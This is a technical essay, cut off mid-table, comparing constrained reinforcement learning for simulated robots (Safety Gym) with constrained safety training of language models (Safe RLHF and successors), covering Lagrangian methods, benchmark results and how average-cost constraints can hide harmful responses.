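# What transfers from constrained reinforcement learning in control to the safety training of language models

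## Constrained reinforcement learning and how it came to language models

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second score, for harm or damage, and sets a limit on it. Engineers developed the idea for communication networks, and machine-learning researchers later applied it to simulated robots. Since 2023, researchers have also used the same mathematics to train language models to be helpful without producing harmful text. It is not obvious how much of what people learned on robots still holds for language models, even though the equations are the same.

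### The constrained problem

A policy is the rule that training adjusts. Given the current state of the world, it assigns a probability to each available action. For a robot, the state is a set of sensor readings and the actions are motor commands. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. The return is the total reward collected during the episode, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ a little below 1. Because the policy and the world both involve chance, the return varies between episodes, so training tries to maximize its expected value, written J_R(π) for a policy π.

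Cost works the same way. At every step the environment supplies a second number, separate from the reward: typically 1 if the robot has just done something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Its expected total over an episode is J_C(π), and people choose a cost limit d. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a decision problem of this kind, "Markov" meaning that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The task is to

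maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

There can be several costs, each with its own limit. An alternative is to set no limits and subtract a penalty for unsafe acts from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei object in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can tell before training which penalty weight produces which level of safety. The robot will be unsafe if the weight is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. A limit is at least expressed in units the designer understands.

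The usual solution method does turn the limit back into a penalty, but it searches for the weight instead of asking the designer to guess it. Write the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Now imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy keeps within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, and L equals J_R. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and the opponent can raise λ forever, driving L to minus infinity. So the policy that does best against this opponent is the best policy within the limit.

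For any fixed λ, the term λd is a constant. J_R and J_C are expected sums over the same steps, so the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at each step. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes λ as the price of violating the constraint, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a hurried policy has a return of 10 and a cost of 40, a cautious one has a return of 4 and a cost of 10, and the cost limit is 25. With λ = 0.1, the hurried policy is worth 6 after the penalty and the cautious one 3. With λ = 0.3, they are worth −2 and 1. They tie at λ = 0.2. The best permitted behaviour is to choose between them with a fair coin before each episode, which gives an average cost of exactly 25 and an average return of 7. Raising the limit to 26 raises the best average return to 7.2, so one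 more unit of permitted cost adds 0.2 to the return, which is the value of λ at the tie.

Neither policy was optimal alone. This is an instance of a theorem by Eitan Altman, which Kushwaha and colleagues restate, that a CMDP with finitely many states has an optimal policy that stays the same over time but may have to randomise. At the correct value of λ, every mixture of the two policies scores the same, including those that break the limit, so knowing λ is not enough to identify the right policy.

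Kushwaha and colleagues also explain why penalising cost with a multiplier λ can work. A policy can be described by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Return and cost are both linear in those frequencies, so the CMDP becomes a linear program, and solving for the best λ gives the same optimal value as solving the constrained problem directly (strong duality). A neural network does not set those frequencies freely, so the theorem is an idealisation of the systems people train. In practice, people imitate it with primal–dual training, which alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ, raising it while cost is over the limit and lowering it while cost is under.

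### PPO and RLHF in outline

For the policy updates in that alternation, robot researchers and language-model researchers have often used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO runs the current policy to collect a batch of experience and estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the policy's average from that state. It then makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowering the rest. Because repeated passes can change the policy far too much, PPO tracks the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and removes any gain from moving that ratio outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, PPO with this clipping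 averaged 0.82, against −0.39 for the same objective with no limit on how far the policy could move. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as an approximation, one that takes little compute, to a trust region, which is a cap on how much one update may change the policy.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is for tasks where nobody can write the reward down. In standard reinforcement learning the environment supplies the reward; in RLHF, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) puts the contrast, the true reward is unknown and has to come from human judgements. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labellers four continuations of a text and asked for the best one, having found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores.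 They trained a reward model r to predict the choices. (Later work mostly compares pairs, and makes the probability that one response beats another a logistic function of the difference in their scores.) Then they ran PPO on

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the response and π_ref a frozen copy of the model from before this training. On average the second term is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference. This KL penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores mean something. It also keeps the text coherent.

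The penalty has the same form as the Lagrangian, with β multiplying distance from the reference model as λ multiplies cost. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end at quite different distances from the reference, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold the distance at a target. Ray and colleagues make a similar complaint about fixed penalties for unsafe behavior in robots. Language-model training thus used an adaptive penalty coefficient four years before it used CMDPs, though the penalty applied to drift from the reference model rather than to harm.

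### A language model as a CMDP

*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) gives the standard translation: prompts are the states, responses are the actions, and the language model is the policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds what drops out. The response does not determine the next prompt, which comes from a dataset, so one prompt and one response make a complete episode, and there is nothing to discount. The field's name for such a problem is a contextual bandit. With a cost added, the CMDP shrinks to

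maximise E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref) subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d,

where R is the reward model, C a cost model that people train on human labels of harm, and E the average over prompts and responses.

| | Simulated robot | Language model in safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Start state | A randomly arranged scene | A prompt from a dataset |
| Action | A motor command | A whole response |
| Length of episode | 1,000 steps in Safety Gym | Usually one step |
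| Source of reward | A formula in the simulator | A reward model |
| Source of cost | The simulator's record of unsafe contacts | Usually a cost model |
| Starting policy | A randomly initialised network | A capable model, kept as the reference |

The cost limit means something different for a language model than for a robot. Safety Gym, a robot benchmark by Ray and colleagues, assigns a cost of 1 to each step with an unsafe interaction and lets users choose the limit. In their own experiments, they set d = 25, so a robot may average 25 such steps in an episode of 1,000. It can take many unsafe steps in one tight corner and make up for them by avoiding unsafe steps elsewhere. A language model that answers once has no later steps in which to do this. Its cost is averaged over prompts, so a very harmful answer to one person can be offset by very harmless answers to others.

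Much of what makes control hard also disappears. A robot has to learn that a turn now leads to a collision fifty steps later, through physics it can only sample. A single response has no such later consequences within the training problem. One can still treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, as *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) does when running PPO. The reward and cost scores are zero until the last token, and every token carries a KL penalty. Some credit assignment therefore remains, but the only state transition is adding the chosen token to the text.

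The reference policy has no counterpart in the robot column. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) notes that it is typically the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, so it can already answer questions before the first reinforcement-learning step. The reference policy also simplifies the mathematics, because the optimal policy for a given score and β is the reference policy with each response's probability reweighted by exp(score/β). Ziegler and colleagues used this formula to compare PPO's results with the exact optimum in a case where they knew the reward function.

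All of this describes single-turn training, which Dai and colleagues list as a limitation of their work. Lambert notes that one can model multi-turn conversations as longer episodes. An assistant that runs commands on a computer for an hour works in states that its own earlier actions produced. Its problem looks much more like the robot's, except that there may still be no simulator to measure the cost.

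### From networks to robots to language models

CMDPs developed in telecommunications. *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* cites early work by Lazar and by Hsiao and Lazar that maximised a network's throughput while keeping delays within bounds. Altman's 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, is the reference that later authors cite for the framework. Its publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. Limits were natural in this setting, partly because instruments can measure delay and packet loss. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* also describes networks that had something like a contract with each user, guaranteeing bounds on loss and delay as long as the user's traffic kept to agreed rates.

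In 2019 Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration and released Safety Gym to measure progress on it. They also address a criticism that matters more for language models than for their robots. Someone still has to specify the cost function, and an error there produces an unsafe agent, so constraints might only be "moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". They reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. They conjecture that separating "do" from "don't" would make safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. The reply is reasonable, but it does not refute the criticism, because a learned cost can also be wrong. Their experiments could not settle the question, because the simulator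 supplied every cost in Safety Gym.

In 2023, Dai and colleagues combined safe reinforcement learning with RLHF and said they were the first to do so. They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, and joined the two with a Lagrange multiplier. Variants from 2024 to 2026 have mostly kept helpfulness and harm separate but changed other parts of the method. Some compute the multiplier before training instead of adjusting it during training, some fit the policy directly to preference data without a reinforcement-learning loop, and some require more than a low average cost.

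### Five things that could transfer

The claim that constrained reinforcement learning transfers to language models can mean at least five different things, and evidence for one often does not support another.

The *formal problem* is the easiest part to transfer. Maximising J_R subject to J_C ≤ d makes sense whatever the actions are, and the bandit version above is a special case. However, this formulation does not guarantee that C measures harm.

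*Theorems* transfer wherever their assumptions hold. Strong duality and the existence of an optimal randomised policy are results about expected values of a given cost function, so they apply equally to scores from a cost model and costs from a simulator. But a guarantee about the measured cost is not a guarantee about the true harm unless someone shows how the two are related.

An *algorithm* transfers if it runs and trains well on language models. An early case is PPO, which Schulman and colleagues tested on simulated robots and Atari games. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied it to a 774-million-parameter language model, leaving many of PPO's settings at their defaults.

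*Empirical findings* need more care. In Safety Gym, Lagrangian methods kept costs near the limit more reliably than constrained policy optimization (CPO), an algorithm that recalculates its penalty coefficient at every update. Ray and colleagues note that this contradicts the paper that introduced CPO, which used different, probably easier environments. Since a ranking of algorithms can reverse between two sets of simulated robots, we shouldn't assume that it holds for text.

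*Evaluation practice* covers what researchers measure and report. Ray and colleagues report the return, the cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. They include the cost rate because they expect robots to learn in the real world one day, where accidents can do harm even early in training. A harmful answer that a language model produces during training, by contrast, usually reaches only a scoring model or a paid labeller.

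## The reference experiments on each side, Safety Gym and Safe RLHF

Much of the evidence about transfer comes from two experiments. In 2019, Ray and colleagues measured how well a plain Lagrange multiplier keeps simulated robots within a cost limit, and in 2023, Dai and colleagues trained a language model with nearly the same algorithm. The papers report success in such different units that their main results can't be compared directly.

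### Safety Gym

A Safety Gym robot has to do a task on a cluttered floor without touching things it should avoid. There are three robots and three tasks. Point moves around a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels with separate motors, so it has to coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and must learn to walk before it can do any of the tasks. The tasks are to reach a marked circle, press the highlighted button, or push a box into a circle. Each success brings a new target, so the return depends on how many targets the robot completes in 1,000 steps. The robot also earns a bonus for progress towards the current target.

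The clutter comes in five kinds. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through but shouldn't. Vases are fragile, pillars don't move, and "gremlins" move quickly. The fifth kind is the wrong buttons in the button task. Three robots, three tasks and two densities of clutter give 18 constrained environments. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so a robot can't memorise one safe route. Perception is fairly easy because each lidar sensor detects only one kind of object, so the robot doesn't have to identify what it senses.

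Safety Gym can report a separate cost for each kind of danger, but Ray and colleagues combined them into a single cost of 0 or 1 per step. Touching a vase therefore counts as much as hitting a gremlin, and doing both at once counts no more than doing either alone. Using one cost keeps the experiment simple because it needs only one multiplier, but the results don't show how well the method handles several limits at once.

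The Safety Gym experiments compared five algorithms. Two ignored the cost: PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits the size of each policy update more explicitly. The other three were PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which add a Lagrange multiplier for the cost, and CPO. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and Doggo trained for ten times as long. Each algorithm ran with three random seeds in every environment.

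Returns and costs vary widely between environments, so Ray and colleagues divided each result by that of unconstrained PPO before averaging. "Violation" in the table below is how far the final cost exceeds the limit of 25, as a share of PPO's excess. Suppose PPO averaged 100 unsafe steps per episode, 75 over the limit. A violation of 0.026 would then mean about 27 unsafe steps, and a violation of 0.593 about 69.

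| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate over training | Return, Doggo only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 0.688 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.054 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.552 |

Both multiplier methods removed almost all of the excess cost but also reduced the return by at least two thirds. CPO kept most of the return but left most of the excess cost in place. The paper ranks any agent that exceeds the cost limit below any agent that stays within it, so CPO's higher return can't make up for exceeding the limit.

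The averages also obscure the constrained methods' failure with Doggo. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 of PPO's return with Point and 0.374 with Car, but only 0.054 with Doggo. Unconstrained PPO can teach Doggo to walk, and constrained training can teach Point to avoid obstacles, but none of the constrained methods taught Doggo to walk safely. A robot that does almost nothing is unlikely to hit many obstacles, so some of the excellent violation scores come from robots that had barely learned the task.

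OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), called the Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO". CPO tries to solve for a step that satisfies the constraint at every update, while a Lagrange multiplier reacts only after the cost exceeds the limit. CPO should therefore be better at staying inside the limit, and the 2017 paper that introduced it had found that it was. Joshua Achiam led that paper and co-wrote Safety Gym with two others.

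Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors. They also left out a learned failure predictor that the 2017 version had used to shape the cost. The multiplier methods also rely on approximations, but they probably recover from errors better, because λ keeps rising as long as the measured cost is too high, whatever the reason. CPO recalculates its penalty from scratch at each update, so it can repeat the same mistake. Ray and colleagues tuned all the algorithms by hand and warn that their results aren't the best each could achieve.

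### Safety-Gymnasium

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym after its link to the physics engine was no longer supported. It added new robots, tasks with a speed limit, versions in which the robot has only a camera, teams of agents, and a pair of robotic hands. The paper also analysed 16 algorithms across 54 environments.

On the speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% less cost and 45% less reward than PPO, a much better tradeoff than in Safety Gym. Nearly every constrained method did well on the speed-limit tasks. The navigation tasks were harder. Their random layouts made costs fluctuate during training, and results varied more between algorithms.

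The published averages only partly support the earlier ranking, and they don't show that multiplier methods beat CPO in general. On 20 navigation tasks, PPO-Lagrangian finished within the limit on 14 and CPO on 8, but TRPO-Lagrangian, which had the lowest violation in Safety Gym, also finished within it on only 8. On the six speed-limit tasks, CPO kept to the limit every time, PPO-Lagrangian five times and TRPO-Lagrangian four. These counts are rough because some of the misses were tiny, such as 1% over the limit.

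Ji and colleagues also compared their own version of CPO with OpenAI's original code on four of the Safety Gym tasks. CPO's cost was between 1.99 and 3.65 times the limit with the original code and between 1.10 and 1.75 times the limit with the new code, though the new code also produced a lower return. Both versions exceeded the limit on all four tasks, but much of the excess in these tests depended on the implementation. If an algorithm's apparent safety can change that much between two implementations on the same simulated robot, comparisons on robots are weak evidence about which algorithm will work best on text.

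### Safe RLHF

OpenAI's 2019 announcement of Safety Gym listed three open problems, including how to combine constrained reinforcement learning with human preferences for rewards and costs. A group at Peking University took this up for language models. Five of its members, Josef Dai, Jiaming Ji, Xuehai Pan, Ruiyang Sun and Yaodong Yang, also worked on Safety-Gymnasium.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B trained on 52,000 examples to follow instructions. They chose it partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers, sometimes to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning needs this variety, since it can make a good answer more likely only if the model sometimes produces one.

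Each round began with labelling, in which crowdworkers checked each pair of prompt and answer against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violation, financial crime and self-harm. They marked the pair as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. This resembles Safety Gym's single cost, since a problem of any kind makes an answer unsafe. Workers then compared two answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, and a complete, well-organised answer wins on helpfulness while a refusal wins on harmlessness.

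Asking about helpfulness and safety separately seems to have made the questions easier to answer. Workers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, against 61.65% when asked for one overall preference. That is still a lot of disagreement. About 200 people applied, and the 70 who stayed had matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time in a test.

Dai and colleagues trained the reward and cost models on these labels, with a cost of zero as the boundary between safe and harmful. In the PPO stage, they then limited the average cost to 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third, so the average answer in the later rounds had to score well inside the safe region.

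Safe RLHF repeated the whole process three times, producing models called Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Each round used the latest model to generate answers for labelling and as the new reference for the KL penalty, so the policy could drift further from Alpaca-7B over three rounds than a single penalty would have allowed. By the second round the model was handling most of the original safety prompts well, so the researchers started red-teaming (deliberately looking for prompts that make a model misbehave) and added the successful attacks to the training set.

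Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Helpfulness also improved, which suggests that the model hadn't simply learned to refuse everything. Dai and colleagues measured helpfulness and harmlessness with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, based on which of two models' answers a judge prefers.

| Elo gain, Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3 | Human judges | GPT-4 as judge |
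|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +363.86 | +244.91 |
| Harmlessness | +237.98 | +268.31 |

On the usual Elo scale, a 238-point lead means winning about 80% of comparisons, and a 364-point lead means winning about 89%. Dai and colleagues describe the human and GPT-4 ratings as almost consistent. Both show that the model improved in helpfulness and harmlessness, though the larger gain was in helpfulness in the human ratings and in harmlessness in GPT-4's.

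The fall from 53% to 2% doesn't show how much the constraint contributed, because each round also brought new prompts, new labels, new scoring models and a better starting policy. Two smaller comparisons give more direct evidence. In the first, the researchers collected a single overall preference for each pair of first-round answers and ran ordinary RLHF. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This supports combining separate labels with a constraint, but doesn't show which of the two made the difference. The second compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, and the multiplier performed better.

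Dai and colleagues wrote some of the test prompts, took others from public datasets, and added a tenth of the prompts from each round of red-teaming. Beaver-v3 had therefore trained against attacks by the same researchers who supplied part of the test. The 2.45% figure is good evidence that training worked on prompts of this kind, but weaker evidence about attacks the team had not thought of.

The Safe RLHF results are now dated. Alpaca-7B was already old when the paper appeared, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge this by recommending a move to Llama 2. Alpaca-7B also started out giving harmful answers to half of the test prompts, which left far more room for improvement than there would be with a model that already refuses most of them.

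### Later models and data

In 2024 the same group repeated the experiment on newer models, starting from three versions of Alpaca built on Llama 1, 2 and 3. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) contains 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question–answer pairs, with 19 categories of harm instead of 14 and three levels of severity. It also has 166,800 preference comparisons, labelled by people and AI together. They credit Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium for the algorithm.

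The table shows how often each trained model beat its own starting model on harmlessness. BeaverTails is the group's earlier dataset.

| Data and method | Alpaca-1 | Alpaca-2 | Alpaca-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, separate labels, Safe RLHF | 83.7% | 63.8% | 77.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, one overall preference, ordinary RLHF | 86.1% | 88.6% | 86.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, separate labels, Safe RLHF | 86.5% | 94.0% | 92.5% |

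On the new data, separate labels and a constraint raised the harmlessness win rate of all three models by 0.4 to 5.7 percentage points. Replacing the old data with the new while keeping the method the same raised it by 2.8 to 30.2 points. Even ordinary RLHF on the new data beat Safe RLHF on the old. In these experiments, the quality of the labels mattered more than the constrained algorithm. Experiments in Safety Gym could not have shown this, because its simulator records contacts perfectly.

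In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to models that read images as well as text. They built another dataset, BeaverTails-V, because in existing ones the image often made little difference to whether a request was harmful. They also capped the multiplier, because training could collapse when they updated it in the ordinary way.

With that ceiling, they trained three models of about 7 billion parameters and tested them on five sets of prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. In all 15 combinations of model and prompt set, the trained model beat its starting point on both safety and helpfulness, with win rates of 53% to 85% for safety and 58% to 87% for helpfulness. On one test, however, a model trained with PPO for safety alone was safer than the constrained version, winning 95.7% of its safety comparisons while the constrained version won 57.9%. This is roughly what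 one would expect, since the constrained method stops optimizing for safety once it has met the limit.

Later papers each change one part of the recipe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) replaces PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other, so it doesn't need a second network to estimate how good an answer is.

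Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, also used GRPO, on a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The model was meant to give harmful help on at most 10% of harmful prompts and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones, limits that are easier to interpret than an average score of −3. On 1,037 adversarial prompts, it gave harmful answers 4.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% after standard GRPO with no limits, and the improvement appeared with all three random seeds. Without a correction to the scores that enforce the limits, the rate was 7.6%.

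*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the original Beaver reward and cost models, in this case to test a new algorithm on a language model with 70 million parameters. The language models in this paper, PKU-SafeRLHF, Safe RLHF-V and Han's experiment range from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. These repetitions make it likely that the recipe works on small models of several kinds, but they can't establish how it behaves on the much larger models that most people now use.

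Researchers have also brought the method back to robots. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on Safety-Gymnasium, applied constrained training to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports safety costs 57% lower on average than SafeVLA's, and a success rate 0.13 higher. Its method maximizes reward where the robot is safe and switches to recovery near danger, using safety scores from a vision-language model. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies on imagined runs from a learned model of the world. A robot's cost can therefore also come from a trained model, and some robot researchers now face the same question as Dai and colleagues about whether to trust it.

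### The two experiments side by side

In Safety Gym, the cost that the algorithm limits is also the cost in the results table, so the violation of 0.026 directly measures how closely PPO-Lagrangian met its constraint. Safe RLHF limited the average score from a cost model, then had people judge whether answers were harmful. The 2.45% judged harmful doesn't determine whether the average score ended below −3, and an average below −3 wouldn't have guaranteed that rate. But the human judgments could have exposed a bad cost model, while Safety Gym had no separate check on whether its costs captured what people care about.

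| | Safety Gym | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Motor commands, each between −1 and 1 | A text response, with a maximum length of 512 tokens |
| Episode length | 1,000 steps | One response |
| Cost source | The simulator's record of unsafe interactions | A cost model trained on crowdworkers' labels |
| Cost range | 0 or 1 per step, so 0 to 1,000 per episode | Any number, with harmful answers above 0 and safe ones below |
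| Limit | An average of 25 per episode | An average of 0 in round one, then −3 |
| Algorithm | PPO or TRPO with a multiplier, compared with CPO | PPO with a multiplier and a KL penalty |
| Who judges the outcome | The simulator, with the same cost as in training | Crowdworkers and GPT-4, plus reward and cost models trained on data from all three rounds |

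## What a constraint promises: an average, a probability or every case

Ray et al. and Dai et al. both limit an average cost. A low average can include some very bad cases, and many more of them when costs can be negative, as in Safe RLHF. Since 2024, researchers have proposed stricter constraints for language models, and each closely resembles one used in robot control.

### Five kinds of constraint

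Let C be the total cost of one robot episode, or the cost model's score for one response. Ray and colleagues note that a CMDP can use chance, conditional value-at-risk and per-state constraints as well as a limit on the average. The last row of the table comes from the Safe RLHF paper.

| Constraint | Condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ d | A high average |
| Chance | P(C ≥ b) ≤ δ | Reaching the level b too often |
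| Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) | The average of C over the worst fraction α of cases is at most d | A high average among the worst cases |
| Per-state | For every state s, the expected cost of the policy's action there is at most d | Any state where the policy is unsafe on average |
| Per-response | C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y the policy can give | Any response with a score above zero |

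A chance constraint does not limit severity. If a robot may exceed a cost of 100 in 5% of episodes, the cost in those episodes can be 101 or 1,000 without violating the constraint. CVaR does depend on severity because it averages the cost over the worst cases.

For a language model, a per-state constraint limits the average cost of the responses to each prompt, so a harmless answer to one prompt can't make up for a harmful answer to another. But a harmless answer can still make up for a harmful answer to the same prompt, and only the per-response constraint prevents that.

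In the control literature, a constraint's name does not always show how strict it is. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates cumulative constraints, which apply to a total or an average, from instantaneous ones, which apply at every time step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a "state constraint" as a limit on the expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states. This limits an average, so a robot may enter an unsafe state in some episodes if it stays out in enough others. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead requires its constraints to hold almost surely, meaning with probability one, even during training.

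One way to constrain every episode rather than the average is to include the remaining safety budget in the robot's state, as *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) does. The budget starts at the cost limit d, and each step subtracts the cost just incurred, with an adjustment for discounting. The budget must not be negative at the end of any episode. Because the state includes the remaining budget, the robot can take a risk early and then drive carefully when little budget is left. In single-turn language-model training, an episode is one response, so a per-episode constraint is a per-response constraint.

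### Averages with and without a floor

A Safety Gym episode can't have a negative cost, so an average cost of 25 limits how many episodes can have a high cost. If a fraction p of episodes have a cost of 100 or more, they contribute at least 100p to the average, and the other episodes can't lower that contribution. So 100p is at most 25, which means that at most a quarter of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more (Markov's inequality). Any episode with an unsafe step has a cost of at least 1, so an average of 0.01 guarantees that at least 99% of episodes have no unsafe steps.

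Markov's inequality limits how often the cost is far above the average, but not how often it is slightly above it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, ran trained policies for 100 episodes on each of two Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25. Three Lagrangian methods met the limit in the median episode, but about half of their episodes were dangerous.

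Safe RLHF uses the same formula with a signed score, positive for harmful responses and negative for safe ones. If 90% of a model's responses score −5 and 10% score +10, the average is 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 10 = −3.5. This meets the limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds, although one response in ten is harmful. If safe responses score −12 and harmful ones +3, up to 60% of responses can be harmful and the average still meets the limit.

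Markov's inequality gives only a very weak guarantee here. To use it, we would have to know the cost model's lowest possible score and add a constant so that no score is negative. If the lowest score were −20, an average of −3 would guarantee only that at most 85% of responses are harmful.

It's also hard to see why a very negative score should count as credit. To train the cost model, Dai and colleagues use the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−C)) to convert a score C into a probability that the response is harmful. A score of −5 corresponds to 0.7% and a score of −10 to 0.005%. Both responses are almost certainly safe by this measure, but the one at −10 can offset twice as much harm elsewhere. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. For a single response this point should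 be somewhere near zero, but averaging signed scores keeps giving credit well below it.

A CVaR constraint reduces this problem. Suppose it requires the worst tenth of responses to average zero or less. If a tenth or more of the responses scored above zero, the worst tenth would all be positive and so would their average. The constraint therefore guarantees that fewer than 10% of responses score above zero. Negative scores can offset positive ones only within the worst tenth. In the example above, the worst tenth averages +10, so the policy violates the constraint.

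### Why Safe RLHF uses an average

Dai and colleagues first state their aim as maximizing expected reward subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for all prompts and all responses that the model generates. They then say that guaranteeing safety for every possible response is "not straightforward using RL methods", and replace the constraint with one on the average cost, E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0. Expected cost has the same form as expected reward, so the usual algorithms can optimize both. Here d is an offset, and d = 3 corresponds to a cost limit of −3 in the rest of this comparison.

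They introduce the offset to control the probability of harmful responses, but it can do this only indirectly. Raising the offset lowers the limit the model must meet. Harmful responses become rarer if all the scores shift down together, but the model can also meet the lower limit by making only its safe answers safer.

The original constraint faces a more basic obstacle, because a language model ordinarily gives every string of tokens some probability, however small. If any response to a prompt would score above zero, the model has some chance of producing it, and the per-response constraint fails. Researchers can hope to approach this constraint, but they can't literally satisfy it without blocking some outputs altogether.

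Constraints on the average are still used. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, from 2026, describes its safety limit as a soft constraint on expected cost, inherited from Safe RLHF.

### Taking away the credit for very safe responses

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the offsetting "safety compensation". They further trained a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint didn't make the model any safer, because it already met the constraint. Their own method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), reduced the number of unsafe responses.

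RePO replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so every safe response has a cost of zero, however safe it is. The average of these rectified costs is zero only if no response has a cost above zero, so constraining that average to zero enforces the per-response constraint. In the example with costs of −5 and +10, the rectified average is 1 instead of −3.5, and the policy fails the constraint. Rectified costs are also never negative, so Markov's inequality applies again.

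The new constraint complicates ordinary primal–dual training. The usual proof of strong duality assumes Slater's condition, which requires some policy to stay strictly below the limit. No policy can have an average rectified cost below the limit of zero, so the condition fails. Peng and colleagues therefore treat λ as a penalty that never decreases. At each update they add an amount proportional to the average rectified cost, up to a fixed maximum.

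They also split each batch of responses by score. For responses with a score of zero or less, they train the model only to be more helpful. For responses with a positive score, they train it on reward minus λ times cost, and divide by 1 + λ to keep the two objectives on a similar scale.

The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which fits the policy directly to preference data for safety and helpfulness in turn. The reward column gives the change in reward from the starting model.

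| Model and method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
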